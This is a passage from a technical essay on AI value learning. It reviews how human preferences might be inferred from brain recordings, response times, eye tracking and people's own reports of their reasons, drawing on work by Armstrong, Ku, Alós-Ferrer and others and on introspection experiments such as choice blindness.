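Preferences are harder to ground in this way than beliefs. Alice's beliefs about the cards should match the cards, but her desire for money doesn't have to match anything, and may be strongest when she has none. An observer would probably have to label her beliefs first, then look at which outcomes the program steers towards given those beliefs. The first step assumes that Alice's beliefs are mostly accurate, which is reasonable for a poker player, but the recordings don't establish it.

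Armstrong calls such assumptions structural assumptions, a wider class that includes normative assumptions. Some are almost trivial, such as the assumption that beliefs and preferences both respond to new information and influence the choice of action. Others have more content, such as the assumptions that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs, that a red face and shouting indicate anger, or that sudden changes in what someone wants tend to come with a personal crisis. Each one excludes some of the bad labellings. Armstrong leaves open how many would be needed. In his optimistic scenario, a few are enough to sort a brain into plausible parts, while in the pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even extensive examples don't separate them.

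### Whether the mechanism contains preferences at all

A commenter on Armstrong's scheme objected that it presupposes that preferences are part of the mechanism. The mechanism might have parameters $a, b, c, d$ and so on, with

$$\text{preferences} = f(a, b, c, d, \ldots)$$

where only the onlookers ever compute $f$. "Alice wants money" would then be a useful summary of how her program behaves, but nobody could point to the line of code that contains the wanting. The commenter also noticed that an observer could always write an equivalent program that computes the "preferences" and then immediately deletes them. Finding a variable of that kind in some model of the agent would therefore prove very little.

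Another commenter replied that every model is in an observer's head, including the decision about where a black box begins and ends. On this view, preferences have the same status as anything else that people describe with a model. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but he thought they might still turn out to be a natural way to divide up the mechanism once somebody had worked out what "preference" should mean.

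Another reply gave the example of a hockey game in which the teams switch sides after the first period. Someone who has described each team's goals separately from its tactics can easily predict what happens next, unlike someone who has only recorded movements on the ice. If the idea of a preference is that useful to people, it will probably be useful to an AI system too. Armstrong answered that people find this division easy because they have a theory of mind, which another kind of agent might lack, and that the question needs experiments.

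The hockey reply seems right about prediction. It helps less with choosing among the possible preferences, because the reversed Alice also wants something, and a description of what she wants predicts her play equally well.

### June Ku's MetaEthical.AI

June Ku has made the most detailed attempt to specify how a system could infer a person's values from their brain. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) introduces the project, MetaEthical.AI, which defines an ethical goal for an AI system in computer code. Ku describes it as "AIXI for Friendliness", after AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that no computer could run exactly.

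The procedure takes as input a complete low-level causal model of the world and a similar model of each adult human brain in it. Ku also assumes unlimited computation. In Armstrong's terms, the procedure has full white-box access to these brains and must infer the labels.

The procedure begins by assigning each brain a decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of credences (degrees of belief) and preferences instead of physical states. The algorithm's structure must match the brain's causal processes, and this match must hold for all possible inputs to the brain, not only those it has received. The algorithm must also compress the brain's behaviour well. Finally, it must be charitable, meaning that it should attribute to the person as much coherence and skill at pursuing their own ends as the other two requirements allow.

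Charity is a normative assumption. It counts against the reversed pair, in which the person always chooses badly, but not against the greedy pair, in which the person never makes a mistake. The match with the brain's causal processes would have to exclude the greedy pair. It probably would, because a brain is unlikely to contain a part that simply rewards whatever action the person is about to take.

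The next step is to assign meanings to the parts of the algorithm. In Ku's account, the simplest mental contents are sense data that refer to their own occurrence. All other contents are logical or causal combinations of these, such as "the cause of this sensation and that one". A person's thought about a solar panel would refer to the panel through the experiences it causes.

A commenter questioned this in the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, using the example of a thermostat whose metal spring opens and closes a switch. Nobody can tell whether the thermostat's goal is to warm or cool the room without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Human desires may likewise depend on what the brain is connected to. Ku replied that a system as simple as a thermostat refers only to its own sensory states, while a brain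 can refer to outside things because its reasoning about causes is better explained by thoughts about those causes than by thoughts about sensations alone.

The commenter then asked for whom this would be the better explanation. A being that knew all the physics could predict which button a person will press without attributing any wants or beliefs to them. The commenter would prefer to tell such a being, "model me according to my own standards for intentionality", meaning for when something counts as having beliefs and desires. Ku regards beliefs and desires as real physical states that play the right role, but it was Ku who chose to make the charity requirement part of how the procedure identifies that role.

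### From a decision algorithm to a utility function

Ku distinguishes a person's final values from the preferences in their decision algorithm. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* defines a brain's rational utility function as the one its decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better higher-order decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value. Higher-order decisions are about what to value or how to decide. For example, a household makes one when it decides to stop letting salesmen influence what it cares about.

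Ku first tried to extract people's higher-order criteria from their brains and apply them directly, but came to think brains are too messy for that. The later version simulates many continuations of each brain and aggregates the values they reach. A continuation gets more weight the better it satisfies the person's own higher-order criteria and the less their values change for unrelated reasons. For example, a continuation in which the household comes to care more about the climate after thinking through what it owes its grandchildren would get more weight than one in which it does so only because it associates solar panels with a pleasant neighbour.

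A commenter asked how anybody could tell a distortion from a real value, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order criteria. This answer is consistent, but it relies heavily on those criteria. Ku said later in the discussion that people's conscious desires and first-order views don't matter much unless the standards they implicitly use in reflection endorse them. The procedure's result might therefore surprise somebody who likes low bills but has never had a view about whether to like them.

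Finally, the procedure combines everyone's utility functions into a single ranking of outcomes. One reader pointed out that a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, so it can't determine whether a middling outcome is better than a coin toss between the best and the worst. Ku accepted the point and planned to have the functions rank lotteries as well as outcomes. Ku also takes the division of the world into distinct outcomes as given, although that division can affect the result.

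Ku knows of only one strictly uncomputable step, the calculation of Kolmogorov complexity, which a finite approximation could replace. Ku expects the remaining steps to be computable but says the amount of computation may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". About 42% of the procedures in the code had an automated test, generally the easier ones, because code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to try out on a real one. Ku regards the proposal as a scaffold in which others can replace individual parts, and hopes it has turned a philosophical problem into an engineering one, though the engineering would require a complete causal model of a human brain, which nobody has.

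### What brain recordings measure

Recordings capture only a tiny part of a brain's activity, but researchers can already use them to predict some choices. Smith, Camerer and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, examined whether brain activity could substitute for unobserved choices. They measured people's brain responses to various prospects when they were not making decisions, and built models relating those responses to choices. They then tested the models on choices not used to fit them, both for new items and for new groups of people. They judged the predictions accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible.

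An AI system would need to meet a higher standard than this before acting on someone's behalf. The test on new people is still encouraging for value learning, because it suggests that a model fitted to some brains can apply to others. However, the models learn which responses matter by matching them to choices, so if people consistently choose badly, a good model will predict the bad choices.

More recent work tries to decode subjective value, or how much an option is worth to a person, from patterns of brain activity. *Largely Intact But Less Reliable and Distributed Neural Representations of Subjective Value in Human Opioid Addiction* (2025) divided the trials of a gambling task into those with high and those with low subjective value. The researchers trained a classifier on functional MRI data from all but one of the scanning runs and tested it on the remaining run. The classifier distinguished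 high from low value in three regions associated with valuation: the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (behind the forehead, near the midline), the striatum and the posterior cingulate cortex. It also worked when they trained it on gambles with known odds and tested it on gambles with unknown odds, or the reverse. This is some evidence that the signal reflects value in general rather than one kind of gamble. In people with opioid addiction, decoding from the prefrontal region was less reliable.

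Electrodes record brain activity in much finer detail than a scanner. *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* (2025) used recordings from individual neurons while people made choices that involved waiting for a reward. The researchers trained a separate decoder for each brain region on half of the data and tested it on the other half.

| Region | Accuracy for the choice | Accuracy for its difficulty |
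|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 78% | 67% |
| Amygdala | 72.6% | 74% |
| Hippocampus | 73.8% | 66% |

These figures probably overstate how well a decoder would do with unselected neurons, because the researchers chose cells that responded to the choice and used the half-second window in which each cell was most informative. A decoder for the choice also adds little if the observer can see what the person picks. The results for difficulty may be more useful, since a hard choice suggests that the options were close in value. But in the amygdala, activity predicted the difficulty of the choice about as well as the choice itself, so an observer couldn't tell from prediction alone which of the two the activity represented.

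### Where the value labels come from

Researchers usually find value signals by working out a person's values from behaviour and then looking for brain activity that correlates with them. In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* (2025), fourteen people stated how much they would pay for single items and for bundles, then chose in a scanner between those goods and a sum of money equal to their own median bid. If a bias inflated the bids, the brain signal that matched them best would carry the same bias.

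In other studies the label comes from a mathematical model of the decision. *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation* (2026) gave people opportunities to cheat and had them predict the behaviour of honest and dishonest groups. The researchers then looked for brain activity that matched a quantity in their model called valuation bias. In this model, someone who cheats more readily after watching others cheat has a biased valuation. One could also say that this person values conformity, and the same scan would fit that description just as well.

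*Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice in disordered and healthy eating* (2025) has a similar problem. It compared people with anorexia nervosa to healthy people. The two groups valued particular foods very differently, but the relation between value and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex didn't detectably differ between them. The relation was weak in both groups, with an estimated effect of 2.39 and a 94% interval from −0.05 to 4.83. If this signal tracks anything, it tracks the value a patient currently places on a food. It doesn't show whether a low value is a symptom of the illness or a preference the patient would still endorse after recovering.

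Brain signals can also differ when choices do not. In *Value signals guiding choices for cannabis versus non-drug rewards in people who use cannabis near-daily* (2025), people repeatedly chose between money and up to six puffs of cannabis, or between money and up to six snacks. They chose in equivalent ways, but in the brain regions they examined, the researchers found value signals only for cannabis. An AI system would be wrong to read the missing signal as a lack of interest in snacks, because people gave up money for them. It is unclear whether the scans of twenty people missed the signal or the brain handles the two rewards differently.

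A preference read from brain activity may also depend on where the person is looking. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* (2026) reports this effect in people who sampled repeatedly from two snack lotteries before choosing one.

### The distance to labelled access

These methods fall far short of structured white-box access. The scans of bundles mostly measured brain tissue in cubes 2.5 millimetres on a side, which in the cortex contain hundreds of thousands of neurons each. Single-neuron recordings are much more precise but cover only a few regions. Neither method reveals the mechanism that produced the choice, which Ku's procedure requires before it can assign labels. Researchers do have one label, "subjective value", but it is a single quantity measured in short tasks with small rewards, and it doesn't separate a household's concern for its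 bills from its concern for the climate.

*Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* (2025) explores devices that would read economic values from the brain. It notes that very few studies have used such abstract signals, whereas devices that decode movement already let people control cursors and robotic limbs.

An observer could still treat a brain signal as noisy evidence, without claiming to have found the preference itself. In the earlier example, after the household bought solar panels, the probabilities were 42% for "money", 42% for "climate" and 16% for "neither". A hypothetical decoder could detect whether a person's valuation signal follows the savings figures or the emissions figures in an offer. If it outputs "savings" 70% of the time for people who care about money, 30% of the time for people who care about the climate, and 50%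 of the time for everyone else, then a "savings" result for this household would change the probabilities to 59% for "money", 25% for "climate" and 16% for "neither".

So even a mediocre decoder could help answer a question that the purchase left open. But to get the 70% and 30% figures, researchers would have to test the decoder on people whose motives they had already learned, probably by asking them.

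## Response times and attention as evidence of preference strength

Response times are much easier to collect than brain scans, and they can indicate how strongly a person prefers the option they chose. A single choice shows only which option the person prefers. Strength matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the solar-panel household could have a fixed-price electricity contract or a variable one that is usually cheaper but occasionally ruinous. An AI system may know that the household prefers a low bill to a middling one, and a middling one to a ruinous one, but to pick a contract it also needs to know how strong each preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar choice between a risky action and a safe one to argue that AI systems should learn preference strength.

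Several methods estimate values from people's tendency to decide faster when one option is much better for them.

### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model treats a decision as a gradual accumulation of evidence. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version of it. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at a rate $r$, which is the value of the first option minus the value of the second. After a time $\tau$ it stands at

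$$E(\tau) = r\tau + B(\tau)$$

where $B(\tau)$ is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of $\tau$. The person chooses the first option if the evidence reaches an upper barrier at $a$ before it reaches a lower barrier at $-a$, and otherwise chooses the second. With the barriers at 1 and −1, the probability of choosing the first option and the mean time $E[T]$ are

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2r}} \qquad E[T] = \frac{\tanh(r)}{r}$$

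and the mean time is 1 if $r = 0$. The formula for the choice is the same as under noisy rationality, with $\beta = 2$. What the model adds is a prediction about time.

Let $Y$ be +1 if the person chooses the first option and −1 if they choose the second. The evidence at the moment of choice then equals $Y$. On average it also equals the drift rate multiplied by the mean time, because the noise averages out. So $E[Y] = r\,E[T]$, or

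$$r = \frac{E[Y]}{E[T]}$$

The strength of a preference is therefore the average choice divided by the average time.

| Value difference $r$ | Chooses the first option | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

The last two rows are hard to distinguish by choices alone. A person with $r = 2$ has a 16% chance of picking the first option 100 times in a row, and a person with $r = 3$ has a 78% chance, so an unbroken run of 100 choices would only weakly favour the stronger preference. The mean response times differ by 0.15, and each mean would have a standard error of about 0.03 or less over 100 decisions, so response times would usually distinguish the two people.

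Response times can also help distinguish a careful household with a mild preference from an erratic one with a strong preference, which choices alone cannot do. With a barrier at height $a$, the choice probability depends only on the product $ar$, while the mean time is $a\tanh(ar)/r$. A household with $r = 2$ and $a = 1$ picks the better option 98.2% of the time, and so does a household with $r = 1$ and $a = 2$. But the first takes 0.48 units of time on average and the second takes 1.93. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) estimate $ar$ from choices alone and $r/a$ from choices and times together, then solve for $a$ and $r$.

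Part of the ambiguity remains because the model assumes a fixed size for the noise. Doubling the noise in a household's evidence, its value differences and the height of its barriers together would leave its choices and response times unchanged.

### Preferences without assumptions about the noise

The drift-diffusion model assumes a particular kind of noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) showed that response times can reveal preferences even if the observer doesn't know the distribution of the noise. The paper models a person whose valuation of each option fluctuates around a fixed average, and who picks whichever option they value more at that moment. If the noise can take any form, the observer can't tell from choice frequencies alone which option has the higher average.

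In one of the paper's examples, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery ticket that pays 20 with a probability of 1/20. Their attitude to risk varies between occasions, and they take the ticket 40% of the time. On average, the ticket is worth about 0.05 more to them than the sure payment, because they sometimes like it a great deal and never dislike it as much. An observer who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that they prefer the sure payment.

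Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add one assumption, that a larger momentary difference in value always produces a faster answer. The observer needn't know how much faster. An option that wins rarely but by large margins should then win quickly. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$, and let $F_x(t)$ and $F_y(t)$ be the shares of $x$-choices and $y$-choices that take no longer than $t$. The paper's first theorem states that the person values $x$ at least as highly as $y$ on average if

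$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t) \quad \text{for all } t$$

This means that, for any time limit, at least half of the choices made within it must be for $x$ rather than $y$. In the lottery example, the fastest choices are all for the ticket, but people choose the sure payment more often overall. The condition therefore holds for neither option, and an observer who relied on it would draw no conclusion rather than the wrong one.

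This test is cautious, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that it isn't so demanding that real data would almost never pass it. If the data come from a model with symmetric noise, or from a drift-diffusion model, the test recovers every preference correctly.

If the noise is symmetric, response times also let an observer rank options that the person has never compared. Suppose a household picks a wind contract over a gas contract 60% of the time, and over a coal contract 80% of the time. Under the paper's second theorem, the observer takes the times for the choices of wind in each pair and finds the percentile given by $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the share of choices that went to wind. For gas this is 0.4/0.6, or the 67th percentile, and for coal it is 0.2/0.8, or the 25th. If these times are nine seconds and four seconds, the household's preference for wind is weaker over gas than over coal,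 so it prefers gas to coal. Comparing means or medians could give the wrong answer. If the observer can also assume that the noise has the same shape for every pair, the third theorem can be used to predict how often the household would choose gas over coal.

This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The model assumes that people pick the option they value more at the time. Somebody who always picked the option they valued less, and picked faster when the difference in value was larger, would produce the same choices and response times. An observer still needs a normative assumption to rule out the reversed reward function.

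### The orthogonal loss

The identity $r = E[Y]/E[T]$ is easy to use if a person answers the same question many times. Training data for AI systems rarely include such repeated answers. Each question may appear only once, so the observer has to fit a function that predicts $r$ for any pair of options from their features.

Sawarni and colleagues consider a simple way to do this. Write $X$ for a pair of options, $r(X)$ for the estimated value difference and $t(X)$ for an estimate of the mean time that people take over this pair. Since the average of $Y$ should equal $r(X)\,t(X)$, the observer could choose the function $r$ that minimises the "naive" loss

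$$E\left[\left(Y - r(X)\,t(X)\right)^2\right]$$

However, any error in $t$ directly causes an error in $r$. Suppose the true value difference is 2, so the average of $Y$ is 0.964 and the mean time is 0.482. If the observer's estimate of the mean time is 10% too high, at 0.530, the loss is smallest at $r = 0.964/0.530 = 1.82$, which is 9% too low. Errors of this size are likely because the mean time is a very nonlinear function of the value difference, even when the reward function is simple.

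Their solution adds a correction that uses the actual response time $T$ and a rough first estimate of the value difference, $\tilde r(X)$, which the observer can get from choices alone:

$$E\left[\left(Y - (T - t(X))\,\tilde r(X) - r(X)\,t(X)\right)^2\right]$$

If the estimated time is too high, $T - t(X)$ will be negative on average, and the correction offsets most of the error. In the example, suppose the rough estimate is also 10% off, at 1.8. The corrected loss is then smallest at $r = 1.98$. The remaining error of 0.02 is small because it is the product of two small numbers, the error in the rough estimate (0.2) and the fraction by which the true time falls short of the estimated one (about 0.09). Statisticians call such a loss Neyman-orthogonal, meaning that small errors in the auxiliary estimates have no first-order effect on the final estimate. To keep the two stages independent,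 the observer can fit the auxiliary estimates on one half of the data and minimise the corrected loss on the other.

For reward functions that are linear in the options' features, Sawarni and colleagues also calculate how precise the estimates become as data accumulate. In the simplest case, a single question with $n$ answers, their formulas give a variance of $\cosh^2(r)/n$ for choices alone and $r/(n\tanh r)$ when response times are included. Matching this second precision with choices alone takes about 1.8 times as many answers at $r = 1$, 7 times as many at $r = 2$ and 34 times as many at $r = 3$. The advantage disappears near $r = 0$, so response times help most with strong preferences, where the choices hardly vary.

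The experiments compared the corrected loss with the naive one and with the standard method, which uses only choices. In the first, the reward functions were linear, and the error of the choice-only method grew rapidly as the rewards became larger. The second used random neural networks as reward functions. The third used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images generated from text prompts, with an existing scoring model standing in for people's true preferences. The corrected loss did best in all three. However, the researchers simulated every choice and response time with the drift-diffusion model that their method assumes. The results show that the estimator works if people decide in this way, but the experiments didn't test whether they do.

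### Tests on recorded response times

Echenique and colleagues tested a related method on real decisions. For a choice $z$ (+1 or −1) that takes time $t$, their loss is

$$\frac{t}{2}\,g^2 - z\,g$$

where $g$ is the quantity they want to estimate. For one observation, the loss is smallest at $g = z/t$, and over many it is smallest at the average choice divided by the average time. It needs no separate estimate of the mean time. It also works for an extended drift-diffusion model in which the evidence starts at a random point between the barriers. Psychologists introduced that extension because errors are sometimes faster than correct answers, which the basic model can't explain. The usual method, maximum likelihood, becomes intractable there, but the ratio stays the same as long as the starting points average zero.

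The data came from an earlier experiment by Amasino and colleagues, in which 100 people each made about 141 choices between a smaller amount of money immediately and ten dollars later. Echenique and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. The drift-diffusion model fitted with response times got 6.27% of these wrong, compared with 7.54% for the same model fitted to choices alone, an improvement of about half a choice per person. A race model, in which evidence for each option accumulates separately and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen, got 12.15% wrong.

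The drift-diffusion model also predicted response times, though perhaps less well than it seems. Only 5.1% of the observed times fell more than one standard deviation from the predicted mean, but at least a sixth should have if the model were exactly right. This suggests that the fitted models overstate how much people's times vary.

The response times also changed the estimates of what people wanted, which is more interesting for value learning. For almost 90% of participants, adding response times slightly raised the estimated discount factor, so they appeared more patient than their choices alone suggested. Even though the difference is small, an adviser deciding whether the solar-panel household is too impatient would want to know that the standard method may exaggerate impatience. The experiment has no independent measure of patience to check this against. The main argument for the higher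 estimates is that the model behind them predicts choices better.

When many people contribute a few answers each, their response times are hard to compare, because one person's slow answer may be another's fast one. Fitting a model to each person avoids this problem. ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, avoids it by never comparing times across people. It sorts the comparisons made by each annotator (a person paid to judge a model's outputs) from fastest to slowest, then fits a reward function in which the gap between the preferred and the rejected option tends to be larger for faster answers. It also puts an artificial item with a gap of zero at the bottom of each list, which pushes the preferred option in every comparison to score above the rejected one. The method uses only the order of the times, so an annotator who takes a break in the middle of a question does limited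 damage. If a list contains only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary learning from choices.

In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, ResponseRank needed 61–83% of the data to match the choice-only method. A method that used raw response times did worse than the choice-only method because it did not adjust for differences in speed.

The results on real annotators were less encouraging. Kaufmann and colleagues found that response times were not a useful signal of preference strength in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model responses, with four annotations for each comparison. They suggest this may be because the annotators also spent time rating the strength of their preference, judging several categories and justifying their answers. Using the annotators' own ratings of strength ("slight" or "clear") raised accuracy on a separate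 benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using the agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points. But agreement counts other people's choices, so it is not process evidence. It measures how one-sided opinion is, which can differ from how strongly any one person feels.

The two studies suggest that response times help when one person makes many simple decisions of the same kind. They give little reason to think that the time stamps developers already have for long texts and complicated forms would help much.

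### Adding gaze

Eye tracking shows how much of a person's response time went to looking at each feature of the options. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines both measures with choices in a single calculation. Thirty students at Xi'an Jiaotong University each made 30 pairwise comparisons of real mobile phone contracts, which differed on six criteria, such as the monthly fee, the data allowance and the initial deposit. An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each criterion.

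The model gives every contract a total value $U$, which is the sum of its values on the six criteria. Writing $I$ for the choices, $R$ for the response times and $T$ for the gaze durations, Bayesian updating then gives

$$P(U \mid I, R, T) \propto P(U)\,P(I \mid U)\,P(R \mid U)\,P(T \mid U)$$

The choice term assumes noisy rationality. The time term makes slow answers more likely when two contracts have similar totals, and the gaze term makes long looks at a criterion more likely when the contracts have similar values on it.

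The researchers fitted the model to 80% of each student's comparisons and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. The best version predicted 81.8% of the held-out comparisons, about 11% better than a model that used only choices. All three versions that used both response times and gaze did significantly better than the choice-only model. The advantage was less reliable when a version added only one of these measures, and one that added only response times did slightly worse than the choice-only model. With 30 students and about six test comparisons per student in each split, the exact ranking of the versions probably doesn't mean much.

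Multiplying the terms is valid only if they are independent, but the time spent looking at the criteria is part of the response time. The students took 28.6 seconds to respond on average, and spent 15.5 of those seconds looking at the six criteria. The calculation therefore counts some seconds twice, which would tend to make it overconfident. Jiang and colleagues assume independence anyway, because modelling choices, times and gaze together would take far more data than anyone can collect from one person.

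Long looks are harder to interpret. The students looked longest at the monthly fee (4.40 seconds on average) and least at the deposit (1.44 seconds), and Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the fee mattered more. Yet under their gaze term, people look longer at a criterion when the options hardly differ on it. Both could be true, since a person may look longest at something that matters to them and is also hard to compare. If the solar-panel household studies the payback table for a minute, it may care a lot about money, or the two quotes may have nearly the same payback period. An observer who knows the quoted figures can partly separate these explanations by checking whether the household still studies the table as long when the payback periods are far apart.

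### When speed reflects something else

Every response time includes time spent reading the question and pressing the button. Researchers usually subtract a fixed delay for this, which works reasonably well for pictures, but the delay for a text may depend on its length and difficulty. An unnoticed delay can make a preference look much weaker than it is. With $r = 2$ and a barrier of 1, a delay of 0.2 raises the mean time from 0.48 to 0.68 and lowers the estimated strength from 2 to 1.41. The error is largest for strong preferences because those decisions take the least time.

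People also differ in how much evidence they want before they decide, and the same person may be more careful about solar panels than about a song. If an observer assumes a barrier of 1 and the true barrier is 2, the ratio of choice to time gives half the true value difference. The observer can still compare decisions that one person makes with equal care, but could wrongly conclude that a hasty person cares more than a cautious one.

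Fatigue can change what response times indicate within a single session, since a tired person may slow down or rush to finish. Jiang and colleagues note that quick answers in their experiment could reflect either clear preferences or rushed choices. Kaufmann and colleagues' method could reduce this problem by comparing times only within all or part of one session, but shorter lists of times leave fewer comparisons to learn from.

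Habit is more troublesome because it can look like a preference. One group of students in the phone experiment answered quickly and consistently, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that they may have been familiar with the task or responding out of habit. In the drift-diffusion model, a habit could mean that the evidence starts closer to one barrier. Suppose a household is indifferent between two electricity suppliers, but the evidence starts halfway to the barrier for its current supplier. The household will stay with that supplier 75% of the time and take 0.75 units of time on average. The average of $Y$ is 0.5, so the ratio of the two averages is 0.67, even though the household has no preference. The extended model that Echenique and colleagues use doesn't remove this error, since it requires the starting points to average zero.

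Impulses cause a similar problem because, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge, they complicate the link between speed and correctness. Someone might tend to grab the chocolate at once but take the fruit whenever they stop to think. If, whatever the deadline, they have chosen chocolate more often than fruit by then, the paper's first theorem implies that they prefer chocolate. An observer who says the quick choices don't reflect what the person values is making a normative assumption that the response times cannot support.

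Even a perfect measurement of $r$ would give only one number for each pair of options. A household that wants solar panels to save money and one that wants them for the climate will both sign quickly if they want them badly enough. Response times could show that the first household is nearly indifferent between two quotes and the second is not, but an observer would need to know how the quotes differ to infer anything about motives. Offering quotes that vary in price and emissions separately would help, and tracking gaze might help further.

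## What people can report about their own reasons

The easiest way to find out whether a household bought solar panels for the money or for the climate is to ask. Response times can't reveal the motive, and gaze gives only a hint of it. The answer may not be accurate, however. Psychologists have argued for half a century about how well people know their own reasons, and in some experiments people confidently gave reasons that could not have been right.

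### Reasons that miss the cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against trusting people's stated reasons. In one study, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

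In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name items such as a detergent. The pairs doubled the share of target answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide.

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. Most people missed this until Maier casually set a cord swinging, and then they typically did it within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord when asked how they found the solution, even under persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some of them a hint he knew to be useless, and all of these people credited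 that hint.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their own responses by judging what would plausibly cause such responses, much as an outsider would, rather than by remembering how they decided. If so, people's reports should be accurate when the real cause is plausible, and outsiders' guesses should be equally accurate.

Nisbett and Bellows tested both predictions. Women read a long file about a job applicant. The researchers varied five details in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had only a one-line summary of each detail guessed how it would affect the ratings.

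| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where most people know what is supposed to count, and the observers were just as accurate there (0.98). On all four judgments, the readers' reports resembled the guesses of people who had never seen the file.

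Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge limits to this evidence. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they say their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' explanations. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Others may have been right that something else mattered more. For instance, the word pairs can't have been the only reason people said "Tide".

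The stocking study may be weaker evidence about introspection than its reputation suggests. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of it fail to identify what introspection could properly be about. A simple version of this worry applies to value learning. A shopper who says she chose a pair for its sheerness is wrong about why she chose it, because the others were equally sheer, but she may still be right that she likes sheer stockings. Her answer would be more useful than her choice to an AI system buying stockings for her.

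People sometimes can't give a reason for a moral judgment. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues asked people about offensive acts in stories written so that nobody came to harm, such as a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and using contraception. Many still condemned the act after conceding that their reasons didn't apply. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. It suggests that the judgment didn't depend on those reasons, but it doesn't show that the judgment was a mistake. People may care about something they can't put into words, or may not believe that nobody was harmed. A value learner that ignored every value people couldn't defend would probably discard much that matters to them.

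### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could usually show only that a group's reasons were wrong, since any one shopper might have had her own reason for preferring the pair on the right. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show that an individual's reasons were wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

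Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes swaps they said afterwards they had suspected. People with unlimited time to choose noticed somewhat more swaps than people with two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Some participants explained their choice by praising features that only the rejected face had, so those could not have been their real reasons.

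Independent raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found no differences in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped ones. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this result, on which invented reasons are the norm and truthful ones need special proof. But the reasons given for unswapped photographs could usually be true and still sound like invented ones. Some people also gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in their hand was solemn, so an explanation can still reflect the real reason after a swap.

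The effect found with faces also occurs with food and drink. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), people at supermarket-style tastings chose between two jams or two teas. Experimenters secretly swapped the pair before people tasted their choice again and explained it. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

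In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. They then used a hidden paper slip to reverse the meaning of some statements without changing the ratings. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to. The researchers asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

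People corrected just under half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. People were more likely to correct a reversal when their original rating was stronger, but they still accepted 31.4% of reversals when that rating was 1 or 9. People who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else. In the survey version on current issues, politically active people were better at noticing them.

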